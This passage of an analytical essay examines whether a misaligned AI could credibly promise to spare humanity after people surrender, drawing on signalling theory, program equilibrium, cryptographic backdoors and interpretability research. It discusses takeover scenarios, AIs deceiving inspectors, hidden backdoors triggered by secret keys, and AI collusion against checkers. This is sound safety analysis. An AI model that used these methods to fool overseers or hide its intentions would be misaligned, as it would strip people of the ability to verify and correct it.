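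How long human labour stays valuable therefore depends more on the AI's constraints than on its intelligence. Today it would be short of nearly everything that people make, including chips, and it might also lack robots for repairs and construction. It would have strong reason to end those shortages, and each new factory that ran without staff would make people less useful. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would also end its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. But an AI that could do that could probably build chip factories and robots too, and could use the extra energy to run more of them. Salib and Goldstein also mention that AIs trained on human writing might simply like having people do certain jobs. They call this speculative, and people could not count on such a preference in advance.

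None of this shows exactly when the AI would stop needing human labour, but it suggests that a promise based on that need would last until the AI had built replacements for its workers. That might take years or decades, whereas a promise of survival has to last indefinitely.

### Owners who produce nothing

Some writers think AIs would leave people alone even then. Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has argued in online debates that war is usually more wasteful than compromise, even for a much stronger side. In his view, an AI that wants resources can earn them lawfully, without the risk of a failed takeover, and people could retire on their wealth while AIs gradually came to run the economy. He makes an exception for AIs that want to steal for its own sake, but expects few of them. He has put the chance that misaligned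 AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

As in the earlier bargaining example, the AI would give people no more than it would lose in a war, and critics doubt that this would be enough. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would occupy roughly 5% of the world's land, and the AI might lose less by attacking than by giving up that much. Barnett also doubts that the usual causes of war between rational parties would apply to humans and AIs, while Goldstein argues that they would.

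War is risky and wasteful, which gives an AI reasons not to start one. Surrender would remove most of that risk and waste. An AI that had been peaceful because fighting was dangerous would lose that reason once people disarmed.

Guive Assadi, also of Mechanize, offers a reason that might still hold after humans surrender. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi assumes that AIs no longer want to hire humans for anything and that people live off the land and shares they own. Assadi argues that AIs would respect this property because they own things too, and a system that can take everything from one group can do the same to another. Assadi compares this with Alaska, whose property is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, but everyone would then wonder who was next.

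Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation was not the only cause. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running farms and factories, so their failure shows only that robbing producers is harmful. Assadi's argument requires that robbing people who produce nothing be harmful too.

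The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who don't, and confiscate only from the second group. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would expect to end up on the wrong side of that line before long, because better models would make them obsolete too. They would want a rule protecting the useless before that happened. Assadi also considered the counterargument that upgrades could keep AIs useful forever, and asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade, since their developers can inspect their workings and records of their training.

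The argument holds only if there is a society of many AIs, none is sure of remaining the strongest, and the weaker ones have enough power to defend property rights. The AIs must also keep treating humans as members of the same property system. If people had surrendered to a single AI that controlled everything, it would have no stronger owner to fear and could take their land without putting its own at risk.

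## Could a costly signal show that the AI is sincere?

An eliminator can make the same promise as a restrained AI, so a restrained AI would want to do something that an eliminator would not copy. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal and have worked out quite precisely when one is informative.

The theory of costly signaling began with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which describes an employer who cannot tell strong workers from weak ones before hiring them. Strong workers produce 2 and weak workers produce 1. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1, in money and effort, and a strong worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

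A weak worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A strong worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. If the employer asks for 1.5 units, only strong workers study, so the employer can identify them by their diplomas even though studying didn't make them more productive. This works only because study costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice, which game theorists call pooling, and the employer couldn't use diplomas to tell them apart.

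An AI's sincerity is harder to signal than a worker's ability. In Spence's model of diplomas, weak and strong workers gain the same amount from being seen as strong, but an AI that would eliminate humans probably gains more from being trusted than one that would spare them. Spence's employer also hires repeatedly, sees how each worker turns out, and corrects any mistaken beliefs about diplomas. People who surrender to an AI can't use the outcome to correct their beliefs and choose again.

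Spence also distinguished signals, which a person can change, from fixed traits such as age, which he called indices. Unless people can read an AI's code, nearly everything they can see of it, including its tone, stated values and conduct, is a signal in this sense.

### Paying now or paying for a breach

Governments also send costly signals, and *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. They can also *tie their hands*, for example by making a public pledge that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

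Tying hands is attractive because a sincere leader never has to suffer the penalty. But Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it mostly helps states that want to look tough. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but hawkish voters have little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to go easy on a rival. In experiments, breaking such a promise brings a smaller penalty than making an empty threat, or none at all. Fearon also doubted that leaders could tie their hands for the long term, since leaders and circumstances change. An AI has no voters to punish it, and after a surrender, the people it made the promise to couldn't punish it either. Its successors also may not share its intentions.

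Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. A sender incurs *instalment costs* later, as the United States does when it maintains a nuclear base in an allied country. It incurs *reducible costs* immediately, but can recover them by doing what it said it would. An AI could promise people a yearly supply of medicine as an instalment cost. However, Quek points out that a sender may be able to stop the instalments, in which case they need some other mechanism to back them. Reducible costs have a similar weakness here, because a victorious AI could recover them whether or not it had kept its word.

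An AI can always irreversibly give up something valuable, for example by destroying it in public, but the AI most willing to do this may be the one people should fear.

### When the wrong AI pays

Suppose that people will disarm if they believe the AI. Using invented numbers again, a restrained AI would then get 10 from the peace, while an eliminator would get 60 because it could kill everyone without a fight. If people don't believe the AI, the restrained AI gets 0 and the eliminator gets 30 by fighting. Being believed is therefore worth 10 to the restrained AI and 30 to the eliminator.

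| | Restrained AI gets | Eliminator gets |
|---|---|---|
| People don't believe it | 0 | 30 |
| People believe it without any signal | 10 | 60 |
| People believe it after it burns 20 units of resources | −10 | 40 |
| People believe it after it gives up the means of killing | 8 | 10 |

If people demand that the AI burn 20 units of resources, the restrained AI refuses because it would end up with −10 instead of 0. The eliminator agrees because it would end up with 40 instead of 30. People who trusted an AI because it burned the resources would therefore be trusting the eliminator.

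Changing the size of the sacrifice wouldn't help. Both kinds of AI would make a sacrifice below 10, only the eliminator would make one between 10 and 30, and neither would make one above 30. To separate them, a signal has to make the eliminator lose more than it gains from people's trust, and the restrained AI lose less than it gains. If both would lose the same amount, no signal can do this while the eliminator has more to gain.

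Giving up the means of killing does meet the condition. It lowers the restrained AI's payoff by only 2, to 8, because that AI didn't plan to kill anyone. The eliminator's payoff would fall from 60 to 10, so it prefers to refuse and fight, which gives it 30.

Unlike burning money, surrendering capability can protect people even when it doesn't show that the AI is restrained. Suppose people would bomb any AI that refused, so that refusing was worth only 5 to the eliminator. The eliminator would then accept, and people could no longer infer from acceptance that the AI was restrained. But they would still be safe from it for as long as it lacked the means to kill them.

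That last condition matters a great deal. If the eliminator could rebuild its weapons once people had disarmed, and doing so lowered its payoff by 15, accepting would still be worth 45 to it, so it would accept. Rebuilding would have to lower its payoff by more than 30 to deter it.

The restrained AI's cost of 2 may also be too low. Yoder notes that even a peaceful state takes a risk when it cuts its forces, because a third party or the state it is trying to reassure may exploit its weakness. A disarmed AI might fear rival AIs, or that people would retrain it or switch it off. If that risk cost it 12, it would refuse too, so its refusal would not show that it was an eliminator. People could lower the cost by promising to leave a disarmed AI alone, but they would have to make that promise credible. Redwood Research regards the difficulty of making human commitments credible as the main bottleneck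 for deals with early AIs.

An AI would take less risk if it could give up the means of attack and keep the means of defence. Yoder says states often can't tell whether the leading weapons of their day are for attack or defence. The problem may be worse with a very capable AI, because its most dangerous asset might be its general skill at research and planning.

### Building trust in stages

Two parties that distrust each other might start with a small step. Kydd (2000) showed that states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe, and Western governments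 could observe their withdrawal.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as a two-round game. In each round, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each state knows its own type, benign or hostile, but not the other's.

| Outcome | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
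| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs in the first round are α times those in the table. Let t be the chance that the other state is benign, and suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and then trust only those that cooperated with them. A hostile state that defects at once can expect 2αt. If it pretends to be benign, it can expect α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second, when it exploits the partner it fooled. It therefore defects at once if α is at least 2t. A similar comparison shows that, when t is below ½, benign states will risk cooperating if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

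If t is one third, the first round separates hostile states from benign ones when α is between two thirds and 2. With smaller stakes, hostile states are tempted to pretend to be benign, and with larger ones, benign states are too afraid to cooperate. If t is 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. The range never disappears, so Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other.

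An eliminator would be harder to expose than the hostile state in the model. That state defects early partly because its partner may also be hostile, in which case pretending gains it nothing. But an AI might be sure that people would cooperate with it. With the same payoffs, it would get 2α by defecting at once and α + 2 by waiting, so it would reveal itself early only if α were at least 2. The first test would therefore have to matter at least twice as much as the final one, which is impossible when the final one decides whether everyone survives.

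Yoder and Haynes also tested the game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When trust was low, 60 to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so even the riskiest friendly gesture came from a hostile player about one time in seven. That error rate may be good enough for a trade agreement, but it is a very high risk to take with human survival.

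### What the AI could offer

The AI in the example might blow up one of its data centres. People would see the explosion, but they wouldn't know whether the AI had first copied everything that ran there, or how much spare hardware it had elsewhere. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar worry about AIs that redesign themselves to be transparent. An AI could secretly change something in its surroundings beforehand, and ruling this out would take a lot of resources. An eliminator could also rebuild the data centre after winning. The explosion would be useful evidence only if the AI had too little left to win a war and people could measure what it had left.

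A confession is harder to take back. Redwood Research suggests that an early misaligned AI could demonstrate that it can reason covertly, report security holes, and disclose the signals that AIs use to collude. People could check many of these claims immediately, and an eliminator would lose each method of attack that it disclosed. But it could report nine security holes and hide a tenth, and people can confirm that a confession is true much more easily than they can confirm that it is complete. Confessing to misalignment also doesn't show that an AI is restrained, because eliminators are misaligned too.

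Helping people build defences might distinguish the two kinds of AI better. A restrained AI would give up little beyond the work of designing vaccines, secure software and sensors, while an eliminator would be blocking its own routes of attack. But an eliminator might hide a flaw in the designs, so people would have to be able to test them without the AI's help. They would also have to ask whom the defences would stop, because an eliminator wants no rivals and so has good reason to help people defend themselves against *other* AIs.

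An AI that cares about some goal in the world, and not about its copies, loses little by letting people shut copies down, as long as one survives to pursue the goal. Having fewer copies running would reduce how much work it could do, but it could restart the others in minutes if it still controlled the machines. The shutdowns may still look like a great sacrifice, because people tend to think of them as a kind of death.

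The AI could also point to the people it has left alive, but an AI that planned to kill them would have spared them too while it still needed them. Yoder describes American observers facing the same problem with China in the early 2000s, because even a hostile China would have behaved well to keep growing stronger. Sparing people becomes good evidence of sincerity only once the AI could safely kill them and would gain from doing so, and by then they can no longer act on that evidence.

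Yoder mentions two ways for a declining state to learn more. One is to withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves there. People could try this with an AI, but an AI that intended to eliminate humanity would behave well if it knew the rest of the world was watching. The other is to maintain limited containment however the rising state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly.

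An ordinary costly signal can work, but only for people who haven't surrendered. In the earlier example, people might keep enough of their defences that an eliminator they trusted would get only 35, while a restrained AI they trusted would get 9. Trust would then add 5 to the eliminator's payoff and 9 to the restrained AI's. Burning 7 units of resources to gain that trust would now separate them, since the restrained AI would end up with 2 instead of 0, while the eliminator would end up with 28 instead of the 30 it could get without trust.

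### Goals on a cosmic scale

These examples assume that the sacrifice matters to the AI. Suppose an AI wants as many stars as possible, and values the second billion as much as the first. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion. If people's trust raised the AI's chance of getting them all from 50% to 51%, that trust would be worth at least a billion stars to it. Everything the AI could destroy on Earth would be worth much less than one star, not counting the delay while it rebuilt. Redwood Research expects powerful AIs with goals like this to ignore most offers and try to take over, and such AIs would find most sacrifices on Earth just as trivial.

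Surrendering capability is different because it lowers the AI's chance of winning. Each percentage point lost means a billion fewer stars for this AI in expectation, and an AI with larger ambitions would lose more. Unfortunately, a restrained AI with the same ambitions would lose just as much, unless it could give up its power over people and still reach the stars. If it couldn't, both kinds of AI would refuse, and people couldn't tell from the refusal which kind they were dealing with.

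An AI with modest wants is easier to test. Redwood Research's examples include one that cares about its own well-being, and one that wants matter arranged in a particular way but cares little about the quantity. If a single data centre would satisfy an AI almost completely, killing everyone would gain it very little. If people's trust improved an eliminator's result only from 30 to 31, having to burn 2 units would deter it, while a restrained AI that stood to gain 10 would still burn them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, accordingly suggests building systems that people could satisfy with few resources, if reliably safe ones prove infeasible.

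Modest goals do not guarantee safety. An AI that wanted one data centre to run forever, with as little risk as possible, might regard people as the greatest remaining risk. People also cannot learn how ambitious an AI is by asking it, because an AI that wanted the galaxy and planned to eliminate humans would claim to want very little.

In *Cheap Threats*, the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain makes a related argument that drones, contractors and allies have made force so cheap for the United States that its threats no longer show determination. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds the evidence weak. Chamberlain's figures show American threats succeeding 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, but they cover only 19 cases, and Sechser's reclassification of three of them lowers the Cold War rate to 27%. Sechser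 also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that is cheap to carry out. That is a good objection about threats, but it doesn't extend to promises, because cheap force makes a promise of restraint easier to break.

### What people would have to see

A signal is therefore most likely to distinguish a sincere AI from an insincere one if the AI gives up some of its power to harm people and people can see that it has done so. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* says that people will probably be able to verify an AI's restraint only in retrospect, except in deals that improve their control over the AI or reduce its means of taking over.

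People would learn more from an AI that handed over its machines than from one that claimed to have deleted every copy of itself, because machines are much easier to observe. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a paperback, so nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. But a copy on a drive can do nothing without machines to run it, and data centres, power stations, chip factories and drone fleets are large. People can count them, occupy them and cut their power.

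Even so, inspectors can only check for dangers they have thought of. An AI that had secretly designed a lethal virus could hand over every drone and data centre on their list while keeping a few vials of the virus.

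## Could the AI prove its intentions by opening its code to inspection?

With a costly signal, people have to guess the AI's intentions from what it gives up. But because an AI is a computer program, it could in principle let people read its code and work out what it would do after they disarmed, which no human leader can offer. Game theorists have studied players who can read each other's code, and their results for short programs are hopeful.

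### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the central idea, program equilibrium, in 2004. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

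One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither wants to switch. Cooperation is therefore stable without a court to enforce it or a later round in which to retaliate.

This program is fragile because it compares code without analysing it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which someone adds a comment to one copy of the program. The comment doesn't change what that copy does, but the original now defects against it.

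*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its axioms prove only true statements, because it then cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

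When two FairBots meet, they cooperate. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection would seem equally consistent. The result, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems rich enough to describe programs and proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and here its opponent is FairBot. The system can therefore prove from the code alone that if P has a proof, then P is true.

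That seems far too weak to establish P. Löb constructs a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then P is true." The system can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has a proof.
2. S, together with the fact that S has a proof, yields P. So if S has a proof, P has one too.
3. FairBot's code ensures that if P has a proof, P is true. So if S has a proof, P is true.
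4. Step 3 ends with the sentence S itself, so the system has now proved S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3, P is true.

These steps amount to a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's search finds such a proof, and it cooperates.

Two FairBots can cooperate without having identical code, even if they are written in different programming languages. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies to that joint statement. A real program can't search forever, but a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such limited programs into Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

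### Reading in one direction

A surrender would need less than this. Humans move first in the promise game, so the AI can see whether they have complied without reading their minds. The AI would only need to commit itself to a program that spares people who comply, and people would need to read that program. With the numbers from the earlier example, people would comply and get 60 instead of 20, and the AI would get 99 instead of 70.

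The theory assumes, though, that the program a player submits is the one that acts, so submitting it binds the player. An AI might show people one program and run another. Cryptographic methods may be able to prove which program ran, but people would still need to work out what it will do. The theory also assumes that whoever reads the program can do this.

Yudkowsky helped design FairBot. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares conclude that two superintelligences could make binding deals by such methods, but that humans couldn't take part because they can't read an AI's mind well enough.

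Their argument also requires people to be choosy. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore exploits any program that cooperates indiscriminately. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if people would have released any AI that asked, a superintelligence would later have no reason to reward them for releasing it.

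Transparency might even help AIs work together against people. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. The researchers consider this dangerous because developers may rely on AIs to check other AIs, and the checkers could collude with the AIs they check. AIs might trust one another in this way long before people could trust any of them.

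### Language models as readers of code

Until recently, programs were poor at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program, and each program could inspect its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, classified about 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and about 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Today's models would probably do better. But the programs came from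 a public library, whose contributors weren't trying to fool anyone who read the code.

In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Before each round, they could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some were instructed to deceive, including through the way their code looked, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, purely self-interested agents took over.

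The game in Glass looks more like the situation after a surrender. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally or keeps all of it, and the other player can do nothing about it. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English that everyone can read. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Among nine strategies, those that shared with cooperative players and took from exploiters did best.

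That result depends on the players taking turns as dictator. With a sum of 60, sharing lowers the dictator's score by about 0.68, while receiving a share raises a player's score by about 3.43. A player therefore still gains by sharing with five others if doing so leads one more player to share with it. A victorious AI would always be the dictator. It would lose 0.68 each time it shared and never receive anything back, so its best strategy would be to take everything, however well people could read its intentions.

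In both studies, the text the players read determines what happens. An AI could write a short, readable program for its dealings with people and promise to follow it. But the AI could stop following the program, so people would still need to understand the AI itself.

### What people would have to read

An AI's behavior comes from a neural network, which may contain a trillion numbers set by training rather than by programmers. People can copy the numbers and run them, but they can't read them as instructions. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AIs to have compact, elegant designs, and their ideas about transparent code don't suit trained systems well. The post compares such systems to the nematode *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 of the worm's neurons but still mostly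 don't understand how those connections produce its behavior.

Later AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect so that others would be more willing to deal with them. The post therefore suggests that AIs could be poor at making credible commitments at first and much better later. This would be bad for people, because they have the most power to demand proof at the beginning, when AIs would be least able to provide it.

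Another limit applies even to readable code. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem applies to "never attacks people" because only some programs have that property. For any program X, one can build a new program that runs X in isolation and attacks people if X finishes. The new program is safe if and only if X runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

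Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that a *particular* program is safe, or from rejecting every program that comes without a proof. FairBot works this way, defecting whenever its search for a proof fails. An AI that wanted people's trust could also try to write itself in a form that is easy to check.

The theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes and the number of possible inputs is finite, so people could in principle test them all. But a network that reads 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs (a 1 followed by 500,000 zeros), so nobody will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them.

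### Hidden triggers

An AI that passes every test could still behave differently on an input nobody tried. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes hidden mechanisms that let the holder of a secret key control a model's output. In one hypothetical example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company can get any application approved by slightly altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

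If the bank can only feed inputs to the model and look at the outputs, the company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model. A digital signature normally proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and, if so, gives the output the sender wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no feasible amount of testing will set off the backdoor.

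A bank that could inspect the model's weights, the numbers set by training, might notice such a check. But for two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues found backdoors that even someone with all the weights and training data cannot detect. The company follows the standard training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. To distinguish the altered numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

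An AI could use the same trick if it trained a new model, handed over the weights for inspection and kept the key. After the surrender, it could send the model a message that no inspector could have produced.

The proof for inspectors with full access covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pre-trained models (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). Other researchers have extended the idea to arbitrary networks, including language models, but their method requires a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

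In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) hid backdoors in a class of deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell a backdoored network from one without a backdoor, because the two kinds have almost the same statistical distribution. But the method works only if the first layer is random and fixed and the later layers roughly preserve distances. The backdoor also has a specific effect, giving its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues add that one of the 2022 backdoors is weaker than it looked, since people without the key can achieve stronger effects than its owner.

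Some backdoors can't be hidden in this way. Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding examples with labels of their choice to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that defenders can reconstruct such a backdoor if they have full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, because they can repeat the attacker's training. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. However, the defenders' examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor, and people wondering what an AI will do after they surrender have no such inputs.

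It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. A user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. By repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer, the user makes errors very rare without learning which sums the program gets wrong. The method depends on the mathematical structure of the correct answers, and nobody knows of a similar structure in the question of how to treat people who have surrendered.

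People could also prevent the tampering by supplying the random numbers themselves and checking that the trainer ran the agreed procedure. But they would have to control the training, which they can't do once an AI has escaped and has its own data centres.

### What researchers could read in late 2026

An AI whose goals went wrong in ordinary training might have no secret key. Researchers could hope to find its real goals by studying its internals, which is called interpretability. They long believed that individual neurons, the simple units inside a network, responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to break the neurons' activity down into cleaner components.

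Several publications in 2026 suggest that a model's neurons are easier to understand than most researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computations with about as few neurons as trained components. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

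*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, came out in November. It reported that switching off all but the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the main part of one open model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Later that month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

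In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an AI that offered to forget how to make a virus might still know how. The auditing methods compare each altered model's neurons with the original's, but people negotiating with a misaligned AI would have no trustworthy original.

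Larger models may also be harder to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that the bigger ones rely on more neurons at any moment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

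Researchers can also see patterns that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

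Even a correct account of every neuron might not reveal what an AI would decide in a situation it has never faced. Someone could find all the concepts an AI uses to think about people and still not know how it would treat them after winning.

### Proving the right theorem

A mathematical proof would be much stronger evidence than an interpretation of the AI's neurons, and AI has made long proofs far easier to produce. A misaligned AI could write a long proof about its own behavior, and people could check every step with a small, well-tested program instead of trusting the AI.

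But the program would check only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. People would have to judge whether the theorem means that they will survive, and nobody has a formal definition of human survival like the one mathematicians have for prime numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no provable theorem about an AI acting in an unknown environment that would mean the AI will be great for everyone. Survival alone is a weaker requirement, but it has the same problem.

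| What the AI might prove | How people could still die |
|---|---|
| It never orders a drone to fire | It releases a virus, or persuades a person to fire |
| Its sensors always detect at least eight billion living people | It feeds the sensors false data |
| In its model of the world, none of its actions kills anyone | The model is wrong or leaves something out |

To close these gaps, the theorem would have to define "human", "alive" and "cause" in terms of the physical world. If the definitions were loose, the AI might satisfy them with frozen embryos or scanned brains. If they were strict enough to rule out every death the AI could have prevented, no AI could prove the theorem, because it can't foresee every earthquake or accident. The AI would probably be better than people at finding loopholes in any wording they proposed.

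This specification gap is smaller for simple devices. Engineers can prove useful things about a lock, for example, because they can list everything it can do.

### When the AI supplies the tools

An AI might offer people a theory of its own thinking, or software that reads its weights and reports whether it is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't tell whether such tools worked. A moderately intelligent AI might be wrong about how it will think once it is much more capable, and a very intelligent one could probably fool them. They have the same worry about safeguards the AI helps build, since an AI able to design robust safeguards could also make them easy to bypass later.

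This objection is weaker for tools that people can check independently, such as a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. People could also train small models to lie about certain subjects, without telling the AI which subjects, and see whether its software detected the lies. They could also run the software on a network with random weights and discard the software if it reported intentions there.

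Passing these tests would be good evidence that the software works on small models, but people would need it to work on the AI that wrote it. The AI could design software that detects lies everywhere except in its own weights. To rule this out, people would have to understand the software well enough to have written it themselves, or have it checked by a second AI that they had better reason to trust.

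### A sincere model and its successor

Even if the tools were genuine and showed that the AI intended to keep its promise, they would reveal only the present model's intentions, and a later version might decide what happens to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect some weaker AIs to keep their deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people and the way they talk still governs much of their behaviour. They expect this link to break down as the AI becomes superintelligent. An inspector would therefore have to examine a young AI and predict how the superintelligence it grows into will make decisions. They consider this far harder than checking whether the young AI believes its own promise.

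The AI itself might be unable to make that prediction, and Löb's theorem shows why it could be hard even for an ideal reasoner. An AI might build only successors it can prove trustworthy. To approve a successor that acts whenever it has proved an action safe, the AI must prove that everything the successor can prove is true. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every sentence P. Löb's theorem implies that it could then prove every sentence, including false ones. An AI with consistent axioms therefore can't give such a successor blanket approval.

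It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Real AIs don't choose their actions by formal proof, so the theorem doesn't stop them from building successors they trust. But they would have to rely on tests and judgement, as human developers do, and could be wrong.

While people still controlled the data centres, they could insist on inspecting each of the AI's successors before it ran. After a surrender, they would depend on the AI to keep submitting its successors for inspection, which is another promise it might break.

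### Would partial lie detection be enough?

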